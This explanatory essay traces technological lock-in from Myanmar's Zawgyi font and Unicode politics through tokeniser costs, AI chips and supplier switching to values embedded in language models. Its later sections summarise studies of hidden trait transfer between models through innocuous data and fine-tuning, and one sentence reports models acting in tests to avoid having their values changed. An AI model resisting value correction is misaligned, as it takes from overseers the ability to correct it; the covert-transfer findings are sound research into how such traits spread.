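In 2019 about 90 per cent of people in Myanmar used Zawgyi, a local font and encoding that had spread with smartphones after 2011, according to Inquirer's *Code War*. Zawgyi used many of the same numbers as Unicode but arranged them differently. For example, Zawgyi stores the Burmese vowel sign ေ before its consonant, as it appears on the page, while Unicode stores the consonant first. Zawgyi also reused numbers that Unicode had given to minority languages such as Shan and Mon, so people couldn't write those languages with it.

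Burmese text in Zawgyi looked garbled to Unicode users, and vice versa. A program can usually recognise an old French file, because é in the old Western European encoding rarely forms valid UTF-8. Zawgyi is harder to detect because some sequences of numbers make sense in both Zawgyi and Unicode. According to Meta's *Integrating autoconversion*, Facebook therefore trained a model to estimate which encoding a post used, and then converted the post for the reader. Facebook had its own reason to help, since its staff found Zawgyi posts harder to check for hate speech, according to The Caravel's *Myanmar Begins Transition to International Font Encoding System* (2019).

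Myanmar's government had moved its ministries to Unicode by April 2019 and launched the national switch on 1 October. Myanmar Digital News (2019) gives the slogan as "Let's Migrate All Together to Myanmar Unicode Standard System". Moving together mattered because anyone who switched early could lose touch with friends who still used Zawgyi. Roughly 10 to 15 per cent of older phones couldn't display Unicode at all, and their owners were often poor. A month after the launch, most popular apps still supported only Zawgyi, according to *Myanmar switch to Unicode to take two years*.

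People in Myanmar didn't all have to switch from Zawgyi to Unicode on the same night, because apps could convert messages during the transition. In this respect the switch differed from the former junta's overnight decision to make the country drive on the right, a comparison quoted in Inquirer. Facebook promised to keep its converters until most people used Unicode. These reports date from around the launch, so they don't show how completely the switch succeeded. Frontier Myanmar's *Zawgyi to Unicode* raised the question of what companies would do with years of old Zawgyi posts.

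### Who decides what gets a number

The most bitter dispute over Unicode concerns Chinese characters. Chinese, Japanese and Korean writers share thousands of them but draw some differently. The bottom of 直 ("straight"), for instance, looks different in Chinese and Japanese print. Under a policy called Han unification, Unicode gives each shared character one number, and the font determines which national shape appears.

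Critics, especially in Japan, objected that readers could see a character in the wrong country's form, and that people could not always record the exact form of a family name. Some also resented a group of mostly American companies making decisions about Asian writing. Defenders replied that many of the differences were like those between typefaces, and that experts from China, Japan and Korea had helped decide which characters to combine. These experts had also kept characters separate if an existing national standard did so.

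Saving space was clearly part of the motive for unifying Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters. The first unified set had 20,902 characters, and three separate sets of that size would have used 62,706 of the 65,536 available numbers. Unicode expanded the range of numbers in 1996 but kept the characters unified. Splitting them would have left old text ambiguous, though unification also has the advantage of making it easier to search across languages. Unicode later added invisible codes that let a writer specify a particular shape for a character.

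In 1996 the Unicode Consortium gave thousands of Korean syllables new numbers, which made existing Korean text unreadable in new software. It then promised never to move or remove a character again. This protects old documents but also preserves mistakes, such as the misspelling "BRAKCET" in one character's official name. In the early 2000s, Cambodian officials complained that the Consortium had encoded Khmer without properly consulting them. Because of its promise, the Consortium could discourage the use of some characters but could not redesign the encoding.

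Anyone can propose a new script, but paying members, mainly large technology companies, have most of the votes. Someone also has to document the script and write the proposal, which is hard for communities with few specialists. Ol Chiki, which Raghunath Murmu created in 1925 for the Santali language of eastern India, entered Unicode in 2008. Adlam, which two brothers in Guinea invented around 1989 for Fulani, did not enter until 2016. Unicode had already added hundreds of emoji in 2010. Japanese phone companies were using emoji in incompatible ways, and Unicode exists to solve that kind of problem, so the usual complaint about this order is slightly unfair.

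### What remains of ASCII

The internet's address system still relies on ASCII letters, digits and hyphens, so a browser converts münchen.de to xn--mnchen-3ya.de before looking it up. Programming languages are a less clear example of lock-in. Most still use English words such as "if" and "while", along with ASCII's brackets and punctuation, but that has as much to do with who designed the languages as with ASCII.

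UTF-8 also gives the shortest codes to the characters that came first in the list. English letters take one byte each, Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic letters usually take two, and Thai letters and most Chinese characters take three. Thailand's older encoding needed only one byte for a Thai letter. In *Hello World*, Pike and Thompson hoped to put all major languages on a "uniform, equal footing", but UTF-8 did not make file sizes equal.

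The extra bytes hardly matter for storage. A Thai novel of half a million characters takes about 1.5 megabytes instead of 0.5, and Chinese text needs fewer characters, which offsets their longer codes. The extra bytes matter more for language models.

### Why some languages cost more in AI

A language model processes text as tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. The tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually starts with the 256 possible bytes. During training, it repeatedly finds the most common pair of neighbouring units in a large sample of text and adds the combined pair to its vocabulary. If the sample is mostly English, it soon adds "th", then "the", then longer words. It adds few combinations for a script that rarely appears, so text in that script is still split into pieces not much larger than single bytes. AI companies usually charge by the token, and a model can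 process only a limited number of tokens at once.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on 2,000 sentences translated into 200 languages. GPT-4's tokeniser needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, and 15 times as many for Shan, a language of Myanmar in which one word for "you" took nine tokens.

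In their figures, the gap for Shan is the product of three factors. The same text needed 1.42 times as many characters as English, and each character took about 2.8 times as many bytes, for 3.94 times as many bytes in total. The tokeniser then combined those bytes much less than it did for English, producing about 3.8 times as many tokens per byte. The total gap is therefore 1.42 × 2.8 × 3.8, or about 15 times as many tokens. This arithmetic doesn't prove what would happen with a different encoding, but it suggests that UTF-8 was a large part of the problem for Shan.

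*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) found that gaps remained even with tokenisers trained on the same content in each language. But the choice of training text can matter a great deal. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) provides the newest measurements, covering 25 combinations of language and script from India. The table shows how many tokens some of them need for each English token.

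| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali (Ol Chiki) | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |
| Mizo (Latin letters) | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |

Bengali and Odia letters each take three bytes in UTF-8, yet GPT-4o's tokeniser needs almost three times as many tokens for Odia as for Bengali. Mizo uses the same alphabet as English but still needs 80 per cent more tokens. Most of the remaining gap between languages therefore seems to come from which languages the tokeniser's developers provided for. OpenAI used the same tokeniser for GPT-5, while the Indian company Sarvam built its own.

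An experiment in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) supports this. Cutting three-byte characters to two bytes before training the tokenisers reduced inequality between languages, measured by the Gini coefficient, by 6 to 14 per cent for vocabularies of up to 64,000 tokens, but by only 2 per cent for a vocabulary of 256,000. The reduction was 5.5 to 10 per cent when Kim and Jung imitated the mix of languages in commercial tokenisers. These figures may understate UTF-8's effect, since two bytes is still twice what an English letter needs.

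The gaps are also large outside India. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) compared translations into 124 languages and regional varieties on six current tokenisers. The median translation needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokeniser. Khmer ranged from 2.43 times with Google's Gemma 3 to 14.32 times with a tokeniser from the French company Mistral. Chinese usually needed fewer tokens than French, even though its characters take three bytes each.

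Arimbur and colleagues estimated the cost of a customer service bot that handles 100,000 chats a month. With GPT-4o, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English, 89,000 in Hindi and 284,000 in Odia. Prices differ even more between companies. With Sarvam's larger model, the Odia bot would cost about 5,100 rupees, although the researchers did not compare the quality of the answers.

More tokens do not necessarily make a model worse. For *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026), Jang, Arnett and Blevins trained small models that read text without a learned vocabulary. Shorter encodings clearly helped with Chinese and Korean but made little difference to Georgian and Tamil. In 2023, some languages needed so many tokens that prompts had too little room for examples, but models can now read far more text at once.

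An existing model is tied to its tokeniser, because it has learned what each token means. But a company can choose a new tokeniser for its next model, and its customers don't have to coordinate or convert any files. OpenAI changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which cut the number of tokens needed for Hindi text by two-thirds. Santali, which has over 7 million speakers, needed slightly more tokens after the change. Sarvam has shown that a tokeniser can represent Santali with far fewer, so its high token count seems due more to neglect than to lock-in.

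## The chips, architectures and suppliers of AI

An AI company can change a model's tokeniser or its architecture (the overall design of its calculations) without its customers noticing. Chips are harder to replace, because programmers have spent almost twenty years writing software for one manufacturer's products. For customers, leaving an AI supplier is harder the more they have built around the model.

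### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available computers and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had the basic methods for using these networks to recognise images, but the methods need huge numbers of simple multiplications, and ordinary processors could do only a few at a time. Graphics chips, designed for video games, could do thousands at once. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. Hooker notes that a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

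The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all of today's language models, suits graphics chips even better. Most earlier language models were recurrent networks, which process words one at a time because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A recurrent network therefore needs 1,000 consecutive steps to process 1,000 words, which leaves most of a graphics chip idle. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, compares all the words in a training text with one another at the same time. A six-layer transformer needs roughly six large steps, however long the text is. The researchers trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight Nvidia chips.

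These comparisons take a lot of computation when a text is long. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs to compare, and one of 100,000 tokens has ten billion. Rival designs such as Mamba, from 2023, instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so a text 100 times longer takes only about 100 times as much work, but the summary may lose a detail the model needs later. Mamba's inventors also had to write special code to make it run fast on Nvidia chips, as one would expect from Hooker's argument.

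Most companies that adopted these ideas have combined them with the transformer. By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot, Nvidia and IBM had all released such hybrids. Some of Alibaba's and Moonshot's models have three layers that need less computation for every layer that makes the full comparison, and IBM's have nine. Alibaba extended the design to its main Qwen3.5 models in February 2026. Hybrids are therefore well established among models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their best models for outsiders to know how common hybrids are among them, but no leading model is known to have dropped the full comparison entirely.

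The Chinese developer MiniMax released a large hybrid in January 2025, then returned to full comparison in every layer for its M2 model that October. Its engineers reported that hybrids did as well on standard tests but worse on problems that needed several steps of reasoning. They also found the software for running hybrids less mature. The weaker reasoning is a difference in quality, while the immature software is an example of the hardware lottery, and it is hard to say how much each mattered.

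A company that wants to change architecture may not have to start from scratch. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang, Paliotta and colleagues turned an existing transformer into a hybrid by reusing some of its weights and then using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The hybrid kept a quarter of the attention layers and did about as well as the original on tests of conversation.

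The general approach to building AI may outlast any architecture. *The AI Regime* (Moggi, 2026) argues that AI research has become path dependent because better chips, better software and designs that improve with size reinforce one another. This favours the few companies that can afford the largest models. A hybrid architecture that the same companies train on the same chips would not change that. But making models larger has also worked extremely well, so its continued use is weak evidence of lock-in.

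### Nvidia's software and its rivals

In 2007, Nvidia released CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. Each programmer who writes a useful tool for CUDA makes Nvidia's chips more attractive to the next programmer, as in Arthur's model. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that adapting the software for running large models to Huawei's chips was slow and brought little return, because developers had tuned most of it to CUDA.

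Most AI researchers do not write CUDA code themselves. They use PyTorch, a free set of tools that also runs on chips from AMD and Google, so it works as a partial converter. But a program moved to a new chip may run slowly until somebody rewrites its most demanding parts, even if Nvidia makes the new chip. FlashAttention-2, a widely used program for the transformer's comparisons, reached only 35 per cent of the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. A new version reached 75 per cent. Nvidia therefore has to rebuild its software advantage with each generation of chips, which gives its rivals regular chances to catch up.

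Google has used its own AI chips, called TPUs, since 2015, and it trained Gemini 3 on them, which shows that a company can build a leading model without CUDA. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's. But using several kinds of chip creates its own problems. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that a configuration error on its Google chips had made Claude put Thai and Chinese characters into some answers to questions in English.

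Large companies can afford to switch chips much more easily than small ones. Suppose adapting a company's software to a rival chip costs $50 million, and the rival chip does the same work for 20 per cent less. A company that spends $5 billion a year on chips would save $1 billion and recover the cost in under three weeks. A company that spends $5 million a year would need 50 years, so it has to wait for somebody else to adapt the software and share it.

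DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has done some of this for Huawei's Ascend chips. In October 2026 it released the software it uses to run its models, and the software works with both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026). In December it added the code it uses to serve paying customers on Ascend chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial traffic for the V4.1 Flash model. Over a two-hour period, the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin, and it then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

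These are good speeds, but they come from DeepSeek's own measurements in favourable conditions. The average request contained about 98,400 tokens, but the system could reuse stored results for 97.2 per cent of them, leaving only about 2,800 new tokens to process. DeepSeek did not publish matching figures for Nvidia chips, the comparison a buyer would most want.

Other companies also can't simply copy the whole system. In *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, points out that DeepSeek has not released everything it uses to store earlier results and spread work between machines. DeepSeek also had to redesign calculations, memory use and communication for Ascend. Zhong adds that running a finished model is easier to adapt to a particular chip than training a new one, because the model's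 weights no longer change. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips and failed.

DeepSeek also had an unusually strong reason to leave CUDA. The US government has restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since 2022, and China's government has encouraged companies to buy Chinese ones. The export controls were the kind of outside shock that David thought a locked-in system needs in order to change. DeepSeek's move shows that a capable company can leave CUDA when it has to, but it is weaker evidence that a company with free access to Nvidia's chips would do so.

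### Chips, buildings and grid connections

Chips wear out or become obsolete much faster than the data centres around them. The table gives rough service lives, based mainly on the assumptions large technology companies use in their accounts.

| Equipment | Approximate service life |
|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | 5–6 years |
| Cooling and backup power | 15–20 years |
| Buildings | 25–40 years |
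| Substations and power lines | 40 years or more |

Estimates of useful life are most disputed for chips. Alphabet and Microsoft assume six years for their servers and Meta assumes five and a half, while Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five in 2025 because AI was developing so quickly. Some investors think even five years is too long, but cloud companies were still renting out Nvidia chips from 2020 in 2025.

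A shortage of electricity can make companies replace chips sooner. Owners normally keep old machines that are cheap to run, as with coal plants. Suppose, though, that a data centre can draw only 100 megawatts and can't get a larger grid connection for several years. If new chips do twice as much work with the same power, the owner could earn twice as much from the same electricity by using them, and so may scrap old chips that still work.

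A building that lasts 30 years could house six generations of chips, but only if it can power and cool them. A typical server rack used to need around 10 kilowatts, while one of Nvidia's 2024 racks needs about 120 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Many older data centres would need expensive rebuilding to hold such a rack. Once a building has enough power and cooling, though, its owner can usually install another manufacturer's chips with some refitting.

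The longest-lived equipment does the least to tie anyone to a particular kind of AI. A substation can supply Nvidia's chips, Google's chips or a steelworks. It is more likely to influence where companies build data centres and, in some places, how much gas they burn. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, could last a long time because each new generation of chips has to run the programs that developers already have, much as new railway wagons have to fit the existing track.

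### Replacing one model with another

Replacing the AI model in a working system often takes weeks of extra engineering, even though in principle a company can do it by editing one line of code. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by the trade news site VentureBeat of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Forty-seven per cent said their company had replaced the model in a working system during the past year while keeping the rest of the system. Of these, 70 per cent needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, including 36 per cent who needed more than a month, and 13 per cent needed almost none.

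In 55 per cent of these companies, the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45 per cent either had to rework the system because performance dropped or went back to the original model.

Most of the difficulty in switching models comes from the prompts, tools and tests that engineers have built around the old one. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that a new model sometimes "just maybe acts differently". Fine-tuning, which is further training to change a model's behaviour, adds work because a company has to repeat it for each new model. Ren Zhang, PayPal's head of AI product, gave this as a reason PayPal now fine-tunes less.

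The survey has serious limits. Marshall notes that it did not ask why companies changed models or which parts they had to rework. Its question also covered companies that moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Some of the 53 per cent that had not replaced a model may have wanted to but found it too expensive, so the survey may understate how hard replacement is.

The sample is probably small as well. In the August survey, 162 companies named a main platform for AI agents, according to Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026). If the October survey was about that size, only about 75 companies had replaced a model, and the 70 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points even if the sample were random. It may not have been, since VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes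 the respondents to its June surveys as self-selected.

A few weeks of engineering is still very little compared with the decades that the IRS has spent trying to replace its master file. Companies also get regular practice at switching AI models, because suppliers withdraw old ones, often within a few years, and a company without its own copy of the weights then has to move to another model. A bank, by contrast, can run the same COBOL program for 50 years. Many companies also avoid relying on a single supplier. Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that 85 per cent of 107 companies used at least two tools for coordinating AI agents, and about two-thirds planned to change platform within a year. However, they may not carry out those plans, and this sample was also self-selected.

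Individual customers have much less to rebuild. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses payment card data on 174 million Americans from January 2021 to April 2026. It tracks people who paid OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI for AI services. Depending on the company, between 20 and 45 per cent were still its customers after a year.

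People who stop paying one company have not necessarily switched to another, since they may have gone back to a free version or stopped using AI. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) reports the study's finding that OpenAI kept 77 per cent of its new customers after one month, 55 per cent after six months and about 45 per cent after a year. So 23 per cent left in the first month, but only about 18 per cent of those who remained at six months left in the next six. Many who left early were probably just trying the service.

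The study has better evidence that switching is easy. Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a better model, the share of its rival's customers who start paying that company rises by about 25 per cent. He also reports the study's estimate that a 10 per cent price rise reduces demand by 46 per cent. Egan and colleagues found that people's preferences for a particular company are much weaker than their preference for AI in general.

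These findings apply to a small group, since only 2.9 per cent of the American consumers in the data were paying for one of these services in April 2026, and the study leaves out free users and business accounts. The study also can't yet show much about newer features that connect a chatbot to the other services a person uses. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, notes that Google began linking Gemini to Gmail, Photos and YouTube only at the start of 2026.

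The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday can type the same question into another one, but a company whose refund system depends on a model has to check that the replacement follows the company's rules. Switching becomes harder for customers as they build more around a model, and AI companies have good reason to encourage this.

### How AI companies could make leaving harder

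Narayanan and Kapur explain in *Up the Stack* why AI companies might need lock-in to make a profit. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and customers can use routing software to send each request to the cheapest one. In economic theory, competition then pushes prices down to the cost of running the models. But investors are expected to spend $4 trillion to $8 trillion on AI infrastructure by the early 2030s. To recover that in five years at a 5 per cent profit margin, the industry would need revenue of $16 trillion to $32 trillion a year. The higher figure is about a quarter of the world's current economic output.

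Business software companies have avoided this problem partly by making it hard for customers to leave. Their gross margins have stayed at 75 per cent or more for decades. Narayanan and Kapur therefore expect AI companies to move "up the stack", from selling access to models towards selling products that become part of a customer's work.

Such a product could hold the customer's past conversations, documents and working methods. They are most concerned about AI agents sold as digital workers, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026. An agent that works with every team could learn many things nobody has written down, such as which client needs a phone call before an invoice. If the company can't move that knowledge to another product, the agent becomes very hard to replace.

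*Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) cites a precedent from databases. SQL, the standard database language, works with many companies' products, but Oracle also offered an extension, PL/SQL, that worked only with its own. Customers wrote decades of business rules in PL/SQL and had to rewrite them if they wanted to leave. Messer is an entrepreneur with a stake in this market, but the history is a good warning that a customer can use a standard model and still get stuck with what surrounds it.

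Narayanan and Kapur may understate the work of switching models when they call it minimal, since the VentureBeat survey suggests that it often takes several weeks. But most of that work comes from prompts and tests, which the customer owns and can rework. If the supplier holds the memory of how the customer's business works, the customer may need the supplier's cooperation to leave.

They also accept that this strategy may fail. Other firms, such as Salesforce and SAP, hold much of the data that AI companies would need, and large customers can demand portability before they sign. Their argument also depends on rival models staying about equally good. If one company pulled far ahead, it could charge high prices without any lock-in, because its customers would have no equally good alternative. Egan and colleagues make the same point about consumers, though they found that the leading models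 had become more alike.

Emotional attachment seems to be a weaker barrier. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users missed its personality and protested until the company brought it back. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026.

### Lost skill as a switching cost

Someone who can easily change AI suppliers may still find it hard to work without AI at all. Kim, Lee and colleagues call this kind of dependence "AI lock-in" in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. They argue that people who rely too heavily on AI lose skills, which leaves individuals, organisations and countries vulnerable if the AI fails or a conflict cuts off access. They develop this argument through scenarios, which are better at showing what could happen than how likely it is.

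Some evidence suggests that skills fade. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it, but in only 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so something else may explain part of the fall.

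People can also learn less of a skill when they use AI to learn it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with unfamiliar programming tools, and randomly chose half of them to have access to AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67 per cent. Random assignment makes this a better test of cause and effect, but the quiz measured what people had learned in about an hour, so it may be weak evidence about a whole career.

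Each person may have good reason to rely on AI even if the result is bad for everyone. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's idea of lock-in to the choice between checking an AI's work and accepting it unchecked. Suppose checking a report takes its author 3 units of effort and saves her 2 by catching mistakes, while saving her colleagues 4 in total. She will not check, because she would spend more effort than she saves. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gains anything, whereas if everyone checked, each person would gain 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 units on average.

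Hila argues that people can avoid this outcome if they communicate and their institutions set standards, for example by requiring authors to check their reports. In his model, people can also change course when they notice that an AI is unreliable. But noticing takes some skill, so the longer they go without checking, the less likely they may be to see a reason to start again. The model is not based on data, and nobody knows how common this pattern is.

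Losing a skill does not always matter. Few people regret that they can't do long division quickly, because calculators are cheap, reliable and available from many companies. The loss matters more when people need the skill to judge the AI's work or to take over in an emergency. A typist could switch from QWERTY to Dvorak in about 100 hours, but a doctor needs years of practice to read scans well, and needs someone who can teach the skill.

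Employers can keep some of these skills alive if they are willing to pay for practice. Airlines already face this problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that pilots' handling skills could deteriorate, and encouraged airlines to have them fly by hand when conditions were suitable. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI, although patients might reasonably object if the AI finds more cancers.

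## Values built into AI models

A model's embedded values are the priorities and judgements it acquires in training, whether or not anyone intended them. They affect, for example, how it answers a question about immigration or whether it encourages someone to quit her job. A customer who changes AI suppliers may find that the new model gives much the same opinions as the old one. Such values could last a long time if they survive further training, pass into newer models or change what people think. The evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

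### How values get into a model

Developers begin by training a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. During this stage, called pretraining, the model picks up grammar, facts and opinions, including ideas about how AI behaves. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models on different amounts of text about AI. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' score for misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent, while adding documents about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

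Next, developers usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then have people, or another AI model, compare pairs of answers, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how each stage changes a model's opinions. They trained several Llama and Qwen models and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion.

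The example answers used in training had a large and early effect. Training one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, raised the share of its answers on immigration that took no side by 38 percentage points. This share was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model on a different set of examples hardly changed the neutral share but made answers in favour of immigration more common.

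Training on comparisons between pairs of answers had less effect, mainly because both answers in a pair usually took the same position. If both favour more immigration, a preference for the clearer one doesn't teach the model which position to take on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage rarely changes a model's values. That seems a little too strong, since one of the three methods they tested raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 27 points.

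Companies also write down the values they want their models to have. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In a training method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and an AI judge then uses the same principles to choose between pairs of answers. The principles affect the model only through training like this, so the model may not behave as the document describes.

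### Whether models return to their old behaviour

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares a model to a spring. Training it on good answers stretches it, and almost any further training lets it move back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining. In the paper's theory, new training disturbs what a model learned from an earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset. If pretraining used 1,000 times as much text as the later training in good behaviour, new training would disturb the good behaviour about 1,000 times as much as it disturbed what the model learned in pretraining.

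The theory assumes that the model learns all the data together, but in practice the good answers come last, so the experiments matter more. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on three sets of examples. They saved a copy of each model after each third of the examples, then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa.

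In all 27 comparisons, the model's average error during training was lower going backwards than going forwards. The median gap was about 8 per cent. In one of the clearest cases the error was 0.167 going backwards and 0.235 going forwards, and in the least clear it was 0.1719 and 0.1721. A simpler explanation than a pull towards pretraining is that only the later copy had already been through the state it was being trained towards.

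A second experiment tested the pull more directly. The researchers trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but got worse faster, and then levelled off. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining, but the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters. According to *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), some examples, especially those that differ most from what the model would have said, cause much more reversion than others, so developers might reduce the problem by choosing training examples carefully.

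If reversion is common, the values that developers add on purpose are easier to lose than those that a model absorbs from old text. But other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can shift a model's values in almost any direction. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers were measured and defensible, and passed OpenAI's checks. The model's views then shifted in the same direction on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while its score on a maths test stayed within one percentage point of the original.

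The two sets of answers pushed the model in opposite directions, so it can't simply have been returning to an earlier state. Reversion may still have played a part. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning training raised the model's score for extreme right-wing answers from 0.09 to 0.28 and for extreme left-wing answers from 0.11 to 0.31, so the model had probably lost some of its general restraint as well as moving to the right.

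Fine-tuning can also change values in ways that nobody predicted. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), models trained to prefer coastal or southern American teams gave different political answers from the original model. Neither moved clearly to the left or right, and both became somewhat less coherent.

Together, these results are poor evidence for lock-in within a single model. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can change its values with a few hundred examples, and making a chosen set of values last is harder. However, in some artificial tests, models have acted to avoid having their values changed.

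### Passing values from one model to another

Developers often use distillation to give a small model some of a larger one's abilities cheaply. The small model can also pick up the larger one's opinions. WildChat's answers came partly from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides, and Bhatia and colleagues think this is why models trained on them became more neutral. One company's caution can therefore spread to other companies' models.

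A developer can filter out opinions that are visible in the data. In 2025, however, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works like this:

1. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
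2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues did not find this effect when the teacher and student started from different models. Their mathematical explanation is that if two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other on any subject tends to move all its weights toward the other's, including those that affect its stated preferences about animals.

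A shared starting model now looks very helpful but not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose training histories are public. They counted a transfer when a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did. The first four rows of the table are for the Pythia family.

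| Difference between teacher and student | Runs with a transfer | Median rise in probability in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Order of the pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Starting weights and order of the text | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Size of model | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these rates was well above chance, but most of the transfers between different models were tiny. The hidden signal may also be fairly simple. A teacher model that favours one animal writes some numbers more often than others. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, students from the Pythia family still showed 40 to 92 per cent of the original effect, but those from the OLMo family showed only 5 to 36 per cent.

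Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In one of their tests, a student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, but in only 13 per cent when given none. The original model named them in 9 per cent. They also found the effect only with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Tang and colleagues did get a transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model had 160 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model in Nief and colleagues' study. It is unclear which result applies to the much larger models that people use.

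When one model is trained on another's output, more data can strengthen a trait that the output carries only weakly. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), researchers told one of Alibaba's Qwen models that it was GPT and used its output to train one of Google's Gemma models. They removed every mention of GPT from the output, but after 100,000 examples the Gemma model's top answer about its own identity was GPT. Preferences for animals and plants passed between the two model families much less reliably.

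These experiments passed a trait on only once, but to last, it would have to survive every new generation of models. If each generation kept 60 per cent of a trait's strength, only about 8 per cent would remain after five generations. Ordinary distillation is probably the more important way for traits to pass between models, because a student model can learn them from its teacher's stated opinions without a hidden signal.

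### The lock-in hypothesis

Values could also last if users pick them up from one model and pass them on to the next. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues describe a loop in which developers train a chatbot on what its users say, and the chatbot then repeats those views to the users. A user who hears her own opinion from a chatbot may mistake it for independent confirmation and become more confident in it. The next version of the chatbot, trained on what she says, then states the opinion more confidently too.

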